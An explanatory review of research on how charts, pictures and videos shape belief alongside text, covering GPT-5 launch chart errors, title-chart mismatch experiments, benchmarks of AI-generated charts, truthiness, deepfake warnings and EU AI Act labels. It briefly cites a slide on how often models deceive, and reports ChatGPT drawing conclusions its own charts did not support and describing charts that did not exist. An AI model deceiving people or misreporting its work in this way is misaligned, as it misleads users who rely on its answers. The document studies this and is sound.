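If the axis starts at zero, a bar's height is proportional to its number. Suppose that the bar for 69.1% is 100 millimetres tall. The bar for 52.8% should then be

100 × 52.8 / 69.1 ≈ 76 millimetres,

and the bar for 30.8% should be about 45 millimetres. On the slide, the first was more than 100 millimetres tall on this scale and the second exactly 100.

Starting the axis somewhere else doesn't help. If b is the value at the bottom of the axis and k is the number of millimetres per percentage point, a bar for the value v has height k × (v − b). The bar for 69.1% is therefore always taller than the one for 52.8%, by

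k × (69.1 − 52.8) = 16.3k

whatever b is. A raised baseline can exaggerate a difference, but no ordinary axis can make 52.8 look larger than 69.1.

Another slide, about how often models deceive, listed GPT-5 at 50.0% and an older model at 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's rate from 50% to 16.5%. So the printed number was wrong, and viewers who trusted the bars would have correctly concluded that GPT-5 deceived less often. If the percentages on the first slide were right, its bars would have misled viewers who trusted them.

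OpenAI published these charts, but AI may not have made them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed staff who "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. OpenAI corrected the blog post, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* found the original livestream video, with the faulty charts, still on YouTube.

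### Titles that favour one side of a chart

Experiments on charts and words have mostly used milder mismatches. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (2018), Kong, Liu and Karahalios showed 104 Americans two charts that could each support opposite messages. One showed the US military budget over about 50 years, in inflation-adjusted dollars and as a share of GDP. The other showed how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, in absolute numbers and relative to their populations. Each chart had a title about only one of its two measures.

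Participants later wrote down the main message of each chart from memory. Of the 101 messages that favoured one side, 77 favoured the side that the title had stressed. Participants often didn't realise where the message came from. A third couldn't remember either title, and one gave the title's content as the chart's main message, then said the title "was not important enough to save to memory".

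Between 80% and 89% of participants called the information neutral, often because it consisted of statistics. A title can change what people remember as the point of a chart, but the titles had no significant effect on participants' opinions about military spending or refugees.

### Titles about data that the chart plays down or leaves out

The same researchers, Kong, Liu and Karahalios, made the mismatch larger in a second experiment, reported in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019). They used the same two topics and recruited 100 people for each of two conditions. In the "miscued" condition, the chart showed both measures, but the one named in the title appeared as pale dotted lines or bars while the other was dark and solid. In the "contradictory" condition, the chart left out the measure named in the title.

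Every participant saw both charts and had to answer factual questions about them, which made the data hard to ignore. Participants then wrote down the charts' main messages from memory. The table shows how many answers matched the title, matched the message the chart emphasized, or gave only the general topic (such as "military spending over the years").

| Measure in the title | Topic only | Title's message | Chart's message |
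|---|---|---|---|
| Pale in the chart | 105 | 68 | 27 |
| Missing from the chart | 93 | 64 | 41 |

Among the answers with a specific message, 72% followed the title when the data it described were pale and 61% when those data were missing, so removing the data reduced the title's lead but didn't eliminate it. No group saw titles that matched the charts, so the experiment can't show how many people would have remembered the chart's message without a mismatch.

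People who saw a title about the military budget rising in dollars were an exception to the totals. Of these, 22 remembered a decrease and only 13 an increase. Their charts emphasized the budget's share of GDP, which had fallen, or showed only that share. When the title was about the falling share and the chart emphasized dollars, 28 people remembered a decrease, as the title suggested, and at most 12 remembered an increase. The line for dollars rises unevenly, while the line for share of GDP falls fairly steadily, which makes the decline easier to recognise. The title seems to have influenced people more when the line was harder to read.

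Depending on the chart and condition, 72% to 87% of participants still called the information neutral. On the military chart, 28 of 100 people found at least a slight bias when the measure named in the title was missing, compared with 13 of 100 when it was shown but pale. Participants also rated the title, the chart and the data as less credible when the mismatch was larger. The title's rating fell most, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. If this carries over to chatbots, a user who notices a mismatch may also doubt the half of the answer that is correct.

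### Why the "contradictory" titles could be true

Suppose a country's military budget grows from $400 billion to $600 billion while its GDP grows from $5 trillion to $15 trillion. The budget has risen by half, but its share of GDP has fallen from 8% to 4%. A title saying that the budget rose would be accurate, and so would a chart showing its share of GDP falling. The refugee charts worked the same way, because the United States had accepted more refugees than most of the countries shown but the fewest relative to its population.

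Kong and colleagues therefore tested no titles that meet the definition of a cross-modal contradiction. The charts neither supported nor refuted the claims in their "contradictory" titles. Someone who accepted such a title and called the information neutral may have been reasonable, so the high share of "neutral" answers isn't evidence that people overlook contradictions. The experiment shows that a title can supply the message people remember even when the chart doesn't include the data behind it. It doesn't show what they would remember or believe if the title stated that 52.8 was less than 69.1 and the bars showed the reverse.

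### Captions about peaks and small bumps

In another experiment, people's takeaways often followed the chart rather than its caption. Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021), in *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, first asked 219 people to mark the most prominent features of 43 line charts. On a chart of US mortgage rates, for example, the obvious feature is the peak of 18.45% in 1981, and a slight rise from 1997 to 1999 is easy to miss. The researchers then wrote captions about features of different prominence. They showed each of 2,168 other people one chart, usually with a caption below it, then hid both and asked for the main takeaways.

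When the caption was about a feature that hardly stood out, people mentioned the chart's most prominent feature more often than the one in the caption. Still, more people mentioned the minor feature with the caption than without it. When the caption was about the second or third most prominent feature, people tended to mention that feature more often than the most prominent one, but the difference was statistically clear in only two of four comparisons.

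Captions had more influence when they added information from outside the chart, for example by attributing the 1981 peak to runaway inflation. Participants said they had relied much more on the chart (about 4.6 out of 5) than on the caption (about 2.7). These ratings may understate the effect of words, because many people in the 2018 experiment repeated the message of a title they couldn't remember.

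A title's wording may also change how people remember the shape of a line. In *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs*, Newman, Bylinskii and colleagues (2018) gave simple line graphs either a strong title, such as "Contraceptive use in Senegal skyrockets", or a milder one that used "rises" instead. After a difficult unrelated task, participants answered a question about a value on the graph or beyond its end. The stronger wording affected their memory of the trend in some conditions, but not in every experiment.

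### When the words win and when the shape wins

The most plausible explanation for these results is that viewers rely on the words when a chart has no obvious message. One refugee title compared the United States with four other countries combined, so checking it meant adding up four bars, which was much harder than accepting the title. Consistent with this, *The role of titles in enhancing data visualization* found that informative titles reduced mental effort, although they didn't make people more accurate or the charts more credible. Viewers rely on the chart's shape instead when they can recognise it at once and the words describe a smaller feature, like the bump in mortgage rates.

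But the experiments also differed in other ways. One used titles and the other used captions below the chart, and people may expect a title to state the main point. The captions about minor features may also have seemed unimportant because those features didn't matter much, whereas the titles were about refugees and military spending, which people argue about. No experiment here varied both the clarity of the shape and the position of the words.

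If the explanation is right, viewers should usually believe the bars over the printed numbers in the chart where the supplement's 22% bar is drawn much taller than the placebo's 20% bar. A sentence explaining that the difference could easily be chance might influence viewers more than the labels do, because it adds information the bars can't show. But this is a guess, because none of the captions or titles in these experiments contradicted their charts.

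### Charts that models generate

A language model can write a program that draws a chart, or an image model can draw the chart directly. The two methods tend to produce different errors.

A program normally draws each bar to match its number, so if the number is wrong, the bar and its label are both wrong and the chart looks fine. A contradiction appears only if the text beside the chart contains the correct number. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on program-drawn charts, using 1,482 tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. They had to find the relevant numbers, calculate the values to plot and write the program. When eight models received the data from a scientific paper without the rest of its text, they averaged 0.69 out of 1 for finding the numbers but only 0.24 for calculating the values.

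The researchers conclude that charts that look plausible often contain wrong data. On market reports, for example, finished charts averaged 0.45 for appearance and compliance with the request, while the calculated values averaged 0.28. But these are averages on different scales, so we can't tell from them how many charts looked right and still contained wrong numbers.

An image model has no such program to keep bars and labels consistent. In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ten image models for 600 infographics and had an AI judge answer yes-or-no questions about each result. The table shows how often the title was right, how often sizes and proportions matched the data, and how often an infographic passed every question.

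| Model | Title | Sizes and proportions | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 98% | 86% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 95% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 54% | 26% | 7% |

Seedream's results are the most worrying for viewers who rely on titles, because it usually put a correct title on a chart whose proportions were wrong. Even Nano Banana Pro, which passed 90% of the individual questions, got only about half of its infographics completely right. With roughly nine questions per infographic, independent errors would leave

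0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39% without a mistake. The actual share was somewhat higher, presumably because errors clustered in the difficult ones.

*PaperBanana* (2026) compared plots that Nano Banana Pro drew directly with plots from code written by Gemini 3 Pro. The directly drawn plots were more attractive and easier to read, but less faithful to the data. They were accurate when there was little data to show, but dense plots contained invented numbers and repeated elements. In *BizGenEval* (2026), GPT-Image-1.5 scored only about 28% on the harder questions about charts and scientific figures. Both tests came out before ChatGPT Images 2.0, so current image models may do considerably better.

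Checking only a chart's text misses some errors. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ArtChart*, describe generated charts in which a correctly written value appears above the wrong bar. To test proportions, they cover all the text in the image with white boxes so that the AI judge estimating the bars' relative sizes can't read the values from the labels.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people without training in data visualization who used ChatGPT to analyse data about films or cars, in 60 sessions overall. ChatGPT sometimes drew conclusions that its own charts didn't support, and the researchers also recorded errors in which the text described a chart that didn't exist. Participants did little to verify the results. Checking is awkward because the chart is the evidence for what the AI wrote, but the AI may have got the chart wrong too. These participants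 at least had the original data file, which someone who gets a chart in an ordinary answer may not have.

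## Whether a picture or video makes a claim more believable

Believing a picture can mean several things. Someone who sees the hair picture might believe that an event happened (a camera recorded a man's hair growing back), believe a claim (the supplement works), or change their attitude (they warm to hair supplements in general). None of these requires the others. A viewer might accept that the man's hair grew back but credit a transplant, or know that the man is invented and still think that the supplement works. Studies differ in which of these they measure, and pictures don't affect them all equally.

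### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make people more likely to believe a claim even when it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) called this effect "truthiness" in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, taking the word from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who defined it as truth that comes from the gut and not from books.

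In one experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half of them fairly familiar and half obscure. Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as the politician John Key at a podium. Students had three seconds to judge whether a claim about each person was true. For some students the claim was "This famous person is alive", and for others it was "This famous person is dead". The photographs made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim, mainly when the name was obscure, even though a photograph of someone giving a speech might reasonably suggest that the person is alive. A test of 48 students in Canada found the same effect.

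In another experiment, 70 students judged whether trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" were true, with or without a photograph of macadamia nuts. The photographs again increased "true" answers, mostly for difficult claims.

Newman and colleagues measured each person's leaning towards "true" with a standard formula:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that the person calls true, and F is the share of false claims they call true. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "true". Across the four experiments, the added material accounted for 5% to 19% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained.

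The effect is smaller than those percentages make it sound. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports three later experiments in which related photographs shifted response bias (c) by an average of 0.16. With a shift of that size, someone who can't tell true claims from false ones would call 56% of them true instead of 50%.

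### Why an uninformative photograph helps

The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which people take in information or bring related ideas to mind. Someone who has never heard of John Key has little basis for judging a claim about him. The flag, microphones and podium in the photograph make it easier to imagine things about him, and people may mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is true. They may also search a photograph for evidence that supports the claim. One participant accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

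People's tendency to trust photographs can't fully explain the effect. In one of the 2012 experiments, some students saw a short description instead of each photograph. Key's description would read roughly "white male, short brown straight hair, political leader, podium". The descriptions increased "true" answers about as much as the photographs did.

Truthiness makes whichever claim people are judging more believable. In the hair answer, a photograph of a comb or a supplement bottle might make the chatbot's own sentence, "no study has shown that the supplement regrows hair," slightly easier to believe. Truthiness is therefore not evidence that viewers believe pictures over text. The before-and-after picture is different because viewers may take it as evidence that the supplement works.

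### When the effect fades or reverses

The 2015 experiments tested what happens when the photograph has nothing to do with the claim, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers. The result depended on what else people saw:

| What each person saw | Related photographs | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Related, unrelated and no photographs | More "true" answers | No clear effect |
| One kind of photograph on half the claims | More "true" answers | Fewer "true" answers |
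| The same format for every claim | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Newman and colleagues conclude that people respond when a claim feels easier or harder to process than they expected. Someone who sees a photograph with every claim has no unillustrated claims for comparison. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, suggests that the experiments in which each person saw only one format may have been too small to detect an effect. However, the 95% confidence interval for related photographs in those experiments ran from −0.11 to 0.07, which excludes the usual effect of 0.16. Illustrating only some of a chatbot's answers may therefore make those answers seem a little truer, but illustrating all of them may not.

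A photograph's effect also depends on which part of the claim it shows. King-Nyberg describes experiments in which people judged predictions such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Rose in three months". People were more likely to accept the prediction when they saw a photograph of the first commodity, and less likely when they saw one of the second. Both photographs were relevant, but the second probably drew attention to the commodity that was predicted to increase less.

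The effect is small enough that experiments often miss it. King-Nyberg estimates its typical size at about 0.2 standard deviations and warns that unpublished studies that found no effect may have inflated this figure. In one of his own experiments, 202 students judged 66% of claims true with a photograph and 63% without. In the next, with 275 students, the difference wasn't significant. In *A picture corrects a thousand words*, Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024) found no truthiness effect among 98 people, either immediately or 48 hours later, although *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) had reported that it lasts.

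Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found no effect of pictures either, but they had planned their experiments to detect larger effects than this one. They found strong effects of repeating a statement and of attributing it to a credible source. Users who already trust a chatbot may therefore believe its sentence mostly for reasons other than the illustration.

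Strongly upsetting pictures may raise belief in a claim more than milder ones do. Vlasceanu, Goebel and Coman (2020), in *The Emotion-Induced Belief Amplification Effect*, had 102 people rate the accuracy of 42 statements from 1 to 100. The participants then saw the statements again with a strongly upsetting picture, a milder one or none, and rated them once more without pictures. Average belief rose by 8.5 points after the strongly upsetting pictures, 6.1 after the milder ones and 5.2 after none. The rise without a picture was probably due to people having seen the statements before. A replication with 100 people gave similar results.

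### A picture of the thing the text denies

In most truthiness experiments, the picture is consistent with the claim in the text. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, tested something closer to a contradiction. They corrected common misconceptions, telling people, for example, that encephalitis inflames the brain, not the liver. Some corrections came with a picture of the misconception, in this case a liver, and some of those pictures had a red X beside them.

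The picture of the liver did not weaken the correction, though people might have remembered the picture and forgotten the word "not". Among 227 people, belief in the misconceptions fell by 2.55 points on a seven-point scale after text alone, 2.56 after text with the picture, and 2.52 when the picture also had an X. In a later experiment, belief after two weeks had fallen by 1.85 points with text alone and 1.71 with the plain picture. That difference could easily be chance, but only 136 people remained in the analysis, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

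These results are reassuring about chatbots that put a decorative picture beside a denial, but less so about the hair picture. A picture of regrown hair looks like evidence that something regrew it, whereas a picture of a liver is no evidence that encephalitis affects the liver. The corrections also gave people the right answer to believe in place of the misconception, which "No study has shown" does not do.

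In *Misinformed by images*, a review of this research, Newman and Schwarz (2024) argue that laboratory experiments may underestimate the influence of images, because on social media a picture may be the only reason someone stops to read a claim. This applies less to chatbots, whose users have usually asked for the answer, but a picture could still determine which part of a long answer they read.

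### AI-generated images beside false headlines

Pictures that look like evidence are harder to study because they differ in many ways. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) took 20 photograph-like images that people had made with the image generator Midjourney and wrote a matching false headline for each. They added 20 real news images with true headlines. The subjects included animals, accidents and natural disasters, but not politics or health.

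The 212 American participants first rated how realistic each image was, then saw its headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for the headline. Later they saw the pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. Belief averaged 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones, so participants could barely tell true headlines from false ones.

Among the false headlines, each extra point of realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 more. If one image scored two points higher than another on both ratings, the expected difference in belief would be

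2 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.29 = 1.3 points.

The result from Guo and colleagues fits the suspicion that a realistic before-and-after picture is more persuasive than a cartoon, but doesn't establish it, because they compared ratings and did not show the same headline with a more and a less realistic image. A picture of an ordinary flood may look more realistic than one of a bizarre animal, but a headline about a flood is also easier to believe without any picture. No group saw the headlines alone, so the study can't show how much the images added.

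Paying close attention to the images may have made people slightly less likely to believe the false headlines. A separate group of 150 people who had not rated the images first believed the false headlines a little more (4.41) and the true ones about as much. Guo and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

After the first belief ratings, participants learned which headlines were false, and their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. Neither realism nor strength of evidence predicted how much they still believed. The corrections and the headlines in the final rating appeared without the images, so the results don't show whether a plain denial works while a convincing picture is on the screen. The researchers also told participants to base their final ratings on the corrections, so some of the drop may show only that they did as asked.

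### Video compared with a transcript

Headlines about accidents and animals mostly report events, so believing the claim is nearly the same as believing the event happened. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) separated belief in an event from agreement with a message in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. In two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total, participants watched short video clips, read detailed transcripts of them, or received no message. The 72 clips were political ads and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19.

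In one clip, Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college. Participants who watched the clip or read its transcript rated whether he had really said this. All participants, including those who had received no message, rated whether they agreed that public college should be free. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the ratings were after video than after a transcript.

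| Outcome | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the ratings follow a normal curve, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen viewer would be more convinced than a randomly chosen reader that the event happened. The chance that the viewer would agree more with the message is 52% or 53%. Across all the clips, the smallest effect of video on belief in the event was larger than its largest effect on agreement.

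Video still added something, because reading a transcript changed agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with no message. But seeing Sanders speak is almost no evidence that college should be free, even though it is excellent evidence that he spoke. The hair picture is more troubling because viewers who accept that a man took the supplement and his hair grew back have a reason, though a weak one, to think that it works. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't separately test whether believing that an event happened leads viewers to believe a factual claim. Their measure of agreement covered opinions about policy as well as messages about matters of fact, such as the benefits of handwashing.

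### Real and fabricated speeches

Those experiments did not use deepfakes. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked whether video also makes invented events more believable. They used speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and presented each as a transcript, an audio recording or a video.

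In one experiment, 501 people knew that half of the speeches were fake and tried to identify which ones. In another, 200 people wrote down what came to mind, and the researchers checked whether their comments expressed suspicion.

| Format | Correct when looking for fakes | Suspected a fake speech unprompted | Suspected a real speech unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 81% | 13% | 9% |
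| Video with sound | 86% | 32% | 6% |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling real transcripts from fake ones, since either president might plausibly have said the words. Voices and faces gave them more evidence, so video made it easier to accept real speeches and reject fake ones. This is compatible with the finding that people believe genuine footage more than a transcript. When nobody had mentioned fakes, though, about two thirds of the responses to fake videos expressed no suspicion.

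Making the fakes more convincing reduced this advantage. When Groh and colleagues replaced the voice actors in their deepfakes with computer-generated speech, people recognised 72% of the fake videos instead of 83%. The researchers made these versions with 2023 technology, and newer fakes probably contain fewer clues.

In another of their experiments, participants heard either a politician giving a speech or an actor reading the same words, with or without genuine video of the speech. Adding the video raised the share of real voices that people accepted as real from about 76% to 84%, and the share of actors' voices from about 15% to 25%. As with the photographs of celebrities, the added picture made people more likely to say yes, whether or not that was correct.

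Clues that a picture is fake would help a chatbot's user much less. Someone who notices that the man in the hair picture has an odd ear can tell that the picture is fake, but not whether the supplement works.

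## What happens when the text says the picture is false

Someone who knows that a chatbot invented the man in the hair picture may still be persuaded that the supplement works. Psychologists call it *continued influence* when information still affects people's judgment after they learn it is false. Most experiments on it use written news stories, but recent ones have tested for it using fake videos with an explicit warning.

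### Why corrected information keeps its influence

In a typical experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says the liquids did not cause the fire. When researchers ask what could have caused explosions during the fire, many readers still mention the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that people usually rely less on the false cause after a correction, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read about it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* reports that this happens even to people who remember the correction. It also happens to people whom researchers warned beforehand that misinformation tends to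 persist.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes two explanations for why a false statement still influences readers after it is corrected. One is that readers remember both statements, but the false one comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. The other is that readers build a mental model of the event and don't fully revise it. Without the liquids, the fire would have no cause, so readers keep them in the model. Corrections work better when they supply another cause, which fits this explanation, though the false statement often retains some influence even then.

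Either explanation could apply to the hair picture. Thick hair probably comes to mind more easily than a sentence about missing studies, and a viewer who stops believing the supplement grew the man's hair has no other explanation for it.

To test the second explanation, Hey and colleagues had 435 people read a report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. One source blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some readers learned which before reading each statement, and others only afterwards. Among readers who knew in advance, a credible accuser increased the accusation's continued influence, and a credible source for the retraction reduced it by a similar amount. Credibility made no detectable difference among readers who found out afterwards, even though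 they knew it before answering the final questions. If people had failed to recall the retraction, late information about the sources should still have helped them, so the result favours the idea of an incompletely revised model.

In an illustrated answer, the same chatbot supplies both the false suggestion and the text that denies it. If these results carried over, greater trust in the chatbot would increase the influence of the picture and the text about equally, so the two effects would roughly cancel. But no source in the experiment retracted its own claim, and people may react differently to a source that does.

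### A fake confession with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people discount a video after reading that it is fake. In their first experiment, 175 Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter. One group read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then watched a deepfake in which Carter seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group read no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

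Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.40, and the warned group averaged 0.87.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added groups that read no warning or only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It also included a real recording of an actor making the same confession. In the third, 223 people in the UK watched a vegan influencer, also fictional, confess to eating meat. The table gives the average guilt ratings.

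| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Confession without a warning | Deepfake after a specific warning | Viewers who believed the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 3 | – | 2.00 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

(The 2.00 is for a real recording, and the 0.43 includes viewers who had read only the general reminder.)

The second experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the warning helped. Without it, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by

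2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points,

and with it by

0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points.

The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, but this estimate is imprecise because these groups had only 34 to 48 people each.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers accepted that the video was a deepfake, yet 54% of those 52 still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. Only 12% of the control group found him guilty based on what they had seen.

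Some of this may be reasonable doubt about the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky apparently counted people as believing it even if they answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake. Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that it is. If the video is genuine, Carter is guilty, and if it is fake, it is no evidence either way and the chances are even. The viewer should then put the probability of guilt at

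0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is slightly above "impossible to say". But doubt probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, viewers who believed the warning should have rated Carter as less guilty than the other warned viewers did, and in the first experiment their average was the same. In the other two, the believers' ratings were somewhat lower.

The general reminder didn't make viewers more likely to call the deepfake fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for it from 2.14 to 0.73. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. A chatbot that prints "images may be inaccurate" under every picture might similarly make the accurate ones less convincing.

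### A fake witness

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments with a warning that went further. In the first, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run. Everyone except a control group then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had seen a local politician drive away from the crash. About half of the viewers first read that the video was a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false".

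The warning lowered guilt ratings considerably, but warned viewers still rated the politician guiltier than the control group did. British viewers found the witness more credible when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This may be because the viewers were better at hearing flaws in a familiar accent.

In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers gave lower guilt ratings when they had heard about the convictions, and also when they had read the warning. But the video still had roughly half as much effect on warned viewers who saw the socialite as on unwarned viewers who saw the doctor. The warning made less difference when the witness was the socialite, possibly because viewers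 already gave her accusation less weight.

Warned viewers also rated the voiceover as less reliable. They may have assumed the warning covered it, since it was part of the video. But if doubt about one part of a message spreads to other parts, a warning about a chatbot's picture might also reduce trust in the correct sentence beside it.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation persisted because viewers had no other explanation for the accident. The video supplied the only suspect. They note that corrections often stop false accusations from influencing people's general impression of a person. *Did he or didn't he?* examined such impressions in three experiments, using 27 statements about a man named John. One damaging statement was that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. For some readers, the researchers later retracted this statement but left in a related hint,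 that he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist. Even with the hint, the evidence for continued influence was mixed.

### Spoken accusations and silent pictures

The most important difference between these videos and the hair picture is that the videos' accusations were spoken. Someone who only listened would have learned as much about the bribe or the hit-and-run as someone who watched. Neither paper included a group that only heard the words or read a transcript, so the experiments can't show whether seeing the speaker made the accusation harder to discount. In the earlier experiments on political ads and COVID-19 clips, video was only slightly more persuasive than a transcript, so the words may account for most of the effect here too.

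The cases were also fictional, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. John Carter never existed, so participants had to imagine a world in which he did, and then imagine that somebody in that world had faked a video of him. Some may have lost track and treated the confession as true within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested confusion. Someone who asks a real chatbot about a real supplement has to keep track of only one fictional element, the man in the picture.

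The warnings also differ from the sentence in the hair answer, which reports only that evidence is missing and denies neither the picture nor the claim. Clark and Lewandowsky warned viewers that the video wasn't genuine, but Carter could have taken a bribe even if somebody faked his confession. Viewers could therefore answer "maybe yes" without contradicting the warning, although they had no good reason to. Spearing and colleagues' warning came closer to denying both the video and its claim, yet the video still had some influence on viewers. But "likely to be false" still allowed them to think that the witness might be right.

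### Pictures with a red X or a green check

If a written warning is only partly effective, a chatbot might mark the picture itself instead. Whitehead and colleagues call such marks "truth tags". They found that neither a picture of a misconception nor a red X beside it changed how well a written correction worked. Their other experiments tested whether a picture of the *correct* answer would help, with or without a green check mark. For example, people saw a picture of a brain beside the correction that encephalitis inflames the brain, not the liver.

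Adding a picture to a text correction made little difference to how much people's belief in misconceptions fell. Among 201 people, belief fell by 2.39 points on a seven-point scale after text alone, 2.41 after text with the correct picture, and 2.36 when that picture also had a check mark. In another experiment, 193 people returned after a week. Their belief had fallen by 2.28 points with text alone, 2.46 with text and a picture of the misconception marked with a red X, and 2.43 with text and the correct picture marked with a check. Belief in uncorrected misconceptions had fallen by only 0.43 points.

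The researchers also asked whether people had come to believe the right answer, a stricter test than whether they had given up the wrong one. Two weeks after the corrections, belief in the right answers had risen by 0.80 to 0.89 points among 640 people, whichever version they had seen. The same experiment included two false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, with similar results, but few participants had believed them beforehand.

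A red X over the thick hair would therefore probably add little for someone who reads the text. It might matter more for someone who looks only at the picture, but Whitehead and colleagues couldn't test this because they put a written correction beside every picture. Their pictures also didn't look like evidence, whereas the hair picture does.

### Labels before, beside and after a picture

In *This photograph has been altered*, Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) showed 2,440 people doctored news photographs with short captions and asked them to rate the images' credibility from 1 to 5. With no label, the average was 3.69. A label reading "Altered", with the explanation that the picture was "fake and manipulated", reduced it to 2.53. With an "Un-altered" label, the average was almost the same as with no label, at 3.72, presumably because people already assumed that a news photograph was genuine.

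Some participants saw the photograph with a label from the start. Others first rated it without a label, answered other questions, and then saw it again with one. Their ratings fell by 0.83 points when they saw the word "Altered", to about the level of the group that had seen the label from the start. Shen and colleagues report no continued influence from the unlabeled viewing.

That conclusion is only about trust in the image. Nobody asked participants what they believed about the event it seemed to show, and a person can call a photograph fake and still think something like it happened, as many viewers did with Carter's bribe. The two ratings were also only a few minutes apart, and even participants who got the label late could see it beside the photograph when they gave their final answer.

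No experiment here tested the same denial before, beside and after the same picture. Warnings shown before videos reduced their influence without removing it, but in the larger experiments the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which is more attention than most labels get. In the study of false headlines with AI-generated images, later corrections halved belief, but the images were no longer on the screen. The waterworks experiment gives some reason to prefer an early denial, because readers who learned late that a source was unreliable didn't revise their conclusions. But calling a source unreliable differs from calling a picture false, so a late label reading "fake" may work better than one reading "written by a blogger".

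A user may well read the text of a chatbot's answer before looking at the picture, but this helps only if the text mentions the picture. A user who scrolls back to the answer a month later may look at the picture first.

A denial has to identify the false picture, wherever the denial appears. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues told 365 people that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the fake alone, barely more than the 20% expected if each had chosen one video at random. People who can't find the fake themselves have to trust whoever labels it, which for an illustrated answer would usually be the chatbot that made the picture.

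### What the EU's label has to say

The European Union's AI Act now requires labels on some AI-generated pictures. Companies that provide image generators must add a machine-readable mark to their output so that software can detect its origin. Businesses and others who use such systems professionally must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, people must be able to see or hear this label without special tools the first time they encounter the content.

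These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. A July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the transparency duties were delayed only for those older systems.

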